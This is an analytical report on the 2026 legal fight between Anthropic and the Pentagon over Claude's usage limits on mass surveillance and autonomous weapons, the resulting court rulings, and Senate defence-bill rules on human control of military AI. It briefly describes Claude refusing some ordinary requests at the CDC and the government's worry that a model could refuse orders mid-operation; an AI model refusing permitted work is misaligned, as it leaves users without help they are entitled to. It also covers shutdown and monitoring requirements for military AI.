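The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military already ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery.

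In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and let the department shut it out of its systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

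Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said "we are very close here".

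Hegseth was threatening Anthropic's sales to other companies as well as its government work. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude under the ban, and more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of the defence agreement.

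### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to make the designation, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
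| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks it | The department can exclude Claude from its contracts |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court relied on the broader definition in the 2018 law. The court did not say that the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, had misread the statute she applied. Because of the ruling, contractors have to remove Claude from defence work if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but they can keep using it elsewhere.

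Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

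The courts also disagreed about why the department acted. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She noted that the two limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and that Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

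If Lin is right, a company might keep its limits by negotiating quietly, but it would give up the public support it could gain by speaking out. On the appeals court's reading, refusing the term was enough to lose all defence work. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic had a wide range of supporters in court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the libertarian Cato Institute, former heads of the military services, and employees of OpenAI and Google. It also lists one from the Information Technology Industry Council, which led the campaign against the Chip Security Act. In the San Francisco case, contractors' associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment without any findings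 or process. A company can object to such treatment and still be willing to sell AI for autonomous weapons, so these briefs are weak evidence of support for Anthropic's two limits.

### The argument that vendors should not decide

The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that courts should review national security claims, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer 2026) he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

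Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a missile attack might not have time for that call. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in military decisions, but even an occasional call could matter if lives depended on the answer.

The government also argued that Claude might fail when soldiers needed it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the appeals court considered:

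- Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.
- An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify it as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

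Neither incident shows that Anthropic would sabotage an operation. The government eventually conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court still thought the concern was reasonable, because Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version through training and the department will need new versions. The majority wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Every AI developer trains its models, so this reasoning could apply to any company that teaches a model to refuse certain requests.

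The department's conduct weakens the claim that Claude was too dangerous to use. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. In April, other agencies began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". On 20 November he said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those limits are much broader than the two that remained in dispute according to the court record.

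### The argument that some uses are unsafe or undemocratic

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Better models and testing could remove that objection. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

The objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude never made a mistake. Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency might lawfully hold travel records, purchase records and social media posts on millions of people. AI could combine them into a profile of each person, which would otherwise take an enormous staff. A promise to follow the law offers little protection against this, because lawmakers may never have considered that the records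 could be combined.

Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because its contract could restrain only the military's use of Claude. Hegseth said that his other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If another company accepts "all lawful uses", the department can still do everything Anthropic refused to help with, though perhaps with a less capable model.

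A law restricting military uses of AI would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. It would also answer much of the government's argument, since elected members of Congress would set the limits instead of Anthropic's executives. The Pentagon would not have to change its contracts, because a contract allowing "any lawful use" would no longer cover a use that Congress had prohibited. The administration might still resist, because Hegseth's statement said the decision belonged to "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people" and did not mention Congress.

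The two limits would require different kinds of law. For autonomous weapons, Congress could mandate tests and human control, and relax the requirements as systems improve. For surveillance, Congress would have to decide what the government may do with data that it already holds or can buy. Testing the model could not settle that question, which divides Congress even when AI is not involved.

### What the Senate committee approved

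In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a set of rules on military AI into its version of the annual defence bill (NDAA). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them in detail. The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators would need to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to:

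- let a human supervise them and step in or shut them down
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give operators enough data to monitor them
- keep records of how they select targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy

The text would also prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The department's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. A repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

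These model-safety conditions go further than anything in the chip bills attached to the same legislation, but they would not ban the autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support. The committee largely endorsed such weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from an existing Pentagon directive that never clearly defined it. The list of requirements narrows its meaning, but a commander might still comply by sending drones into an area, letting them choose their own targets and keeping a way to call them back.

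Surveillance got less attention, and the committee's text was less specific about protecting Americans from it than other proposals by Democratic senators. The text therefore included a weaker version of Anthropic's limit on surveillance than of its other limit, which was itself only partly included.

The text largely followed a bill that two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced on 8 June. It also took substantial parts from a bill by two other Democrats, Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Three more Democratic senators, Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand, had their own proposals. Gillibrand's would have banned the use of AI to target nuclear weapons as well as to launch them, but the committee left out the ban on targeting.

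The Republican majority accepted the rules into the committee's base text, the draft from which members start work, so supporters did not need to win a vote on an amendment. The committee and the House each voted on their version of the bill as a whole, so those votes can't show how many senators wanted the AI rules or how many House members wanted the AI incident programme.

### Why the rules got into the defence bill

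Timing partly explains why the separate bills had no Republican sponsors, so their absence is weaker evidence that linkage helped than it first appears. Reed and Coons introduced their bill only two days before the committee finished its work, which left little time to recruit co-sponsors. They probably wrote it for the defence bill from the start. Reed was also the committee's senior Democrat, so he could negotiate over the base text in a way that most sponsors could not.

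A Republican could also accept these rules as part of a long defence bill at less political risk than by sponsoring them in a separate one. Trump had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" in February, so a separate bill on autonomous weapons and surveillance might have looked like siding with the company against him.

The rules' content probably mattered as well. Three goals could have made them attractive to members who did not prioritize AI safety.

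Putting existing policy into law is the explanation that best fits the committee's choices. The department already had to ensure human judgement and had a review process for autonomous weapons, so writing both into law added a limited burden. Supporters still gained something, because Hegseth can rewrite a directive himself but would need Congress to change a law. His January memo, which dismissed "Utopian Idealism" in a heading, gave them reason to worry about the directive. The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons was also familiar, since Ken Buck, a Republican, had joined Democrats in proposing one in 2023. The newer and stricter proposals, on nuclear targeting and surveillance, did worse.

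Military commanders and people worried about losing control of AI both want a drone that hits the right target and stops when ordered. The same test serves both groups, so neither has to make a concession, as with the connected-device law. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the appeals court hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable". He saw this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, while Anthropic had used much the same concern to argue against putting Claude in charge of weapons.

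But reliability is an argument for only some safety conditions, such as testing, monitoring and a way to shut a system down. A model that refuses an order on ethical grounds looks broken to an officer, and the appeals court accepted the department's fear that such a refusal could lead to deaths. Reliability is also no reason to limit surveillance, because a surveillance system that works well may be a greater threat than one that doesn't.

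There is less evidence that some Republicans wanted to assert Congress's own authority. The introduction to Field (2026), *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which may have motivated them. But if that had been their main motive, they would also have had good reason to support detailed limits on surveillance, which would restrain the executive most directly. Perhaps they held back to avoid another fight with Trump.

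A simpler possibility is that the rules on human control won support because the committee's bill paired them with an expansion of the military's use of autonomous systems and a new command for them. The bill gave something both to members who wanted more of these weapons and to members who wanted human control over them. This resembles the trade in the 100-vote example, but members did not vote on the rules and the expansion separately, so it is impossible to say whether the rules would have failed without the expansion.

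Accepting the rules did not at first win Republicans the Democratic votes they may have hoped for on the defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked debate on it in July over Iran and spending. A safety provision may win a bill some support, but not enough to overcome a disagreement about a war.

### What could survive the final negotiation

Negotiators had not released the final defence bill at the start of December, so it was unclear which AI rules had survived. Incident reporting had the best prospects because the House bill and the Senate committee's text both included a version of it, and because it costs little and forbids nothing. If a drone mistook a school bus for a military truck and its operator cancelled the strike, a shared record of the near miss could warn every other unit that uses the same software, and the department could act on it without banning the drone.

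The human-control rules are more vulnerable to removal. They came from the Senate, and if the House bill has nothing similar, House negotiators or the White House could ask to drop them, as happened with the GAIN AI Act. The Democrats' win in November gave supporters of the rules more bargaining power, as it did the sponsors of the chip bills. Legal 500 reports that Democrats have also promised close oversight of the Pentagon's contracting decisions.

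Even if the rules became law, they might be hard to enforce. The Senate text gives the Pentagon's testing office the job of checking these systems, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. As the Arms Control Association describes them, the rules also would not give a company any right to attach limits of its own. A supplier that asks for more protection than Congress has written into law could still lose its defence business, unless the full appeals court reverses the September ruling or Congress narrows the 2018 law.
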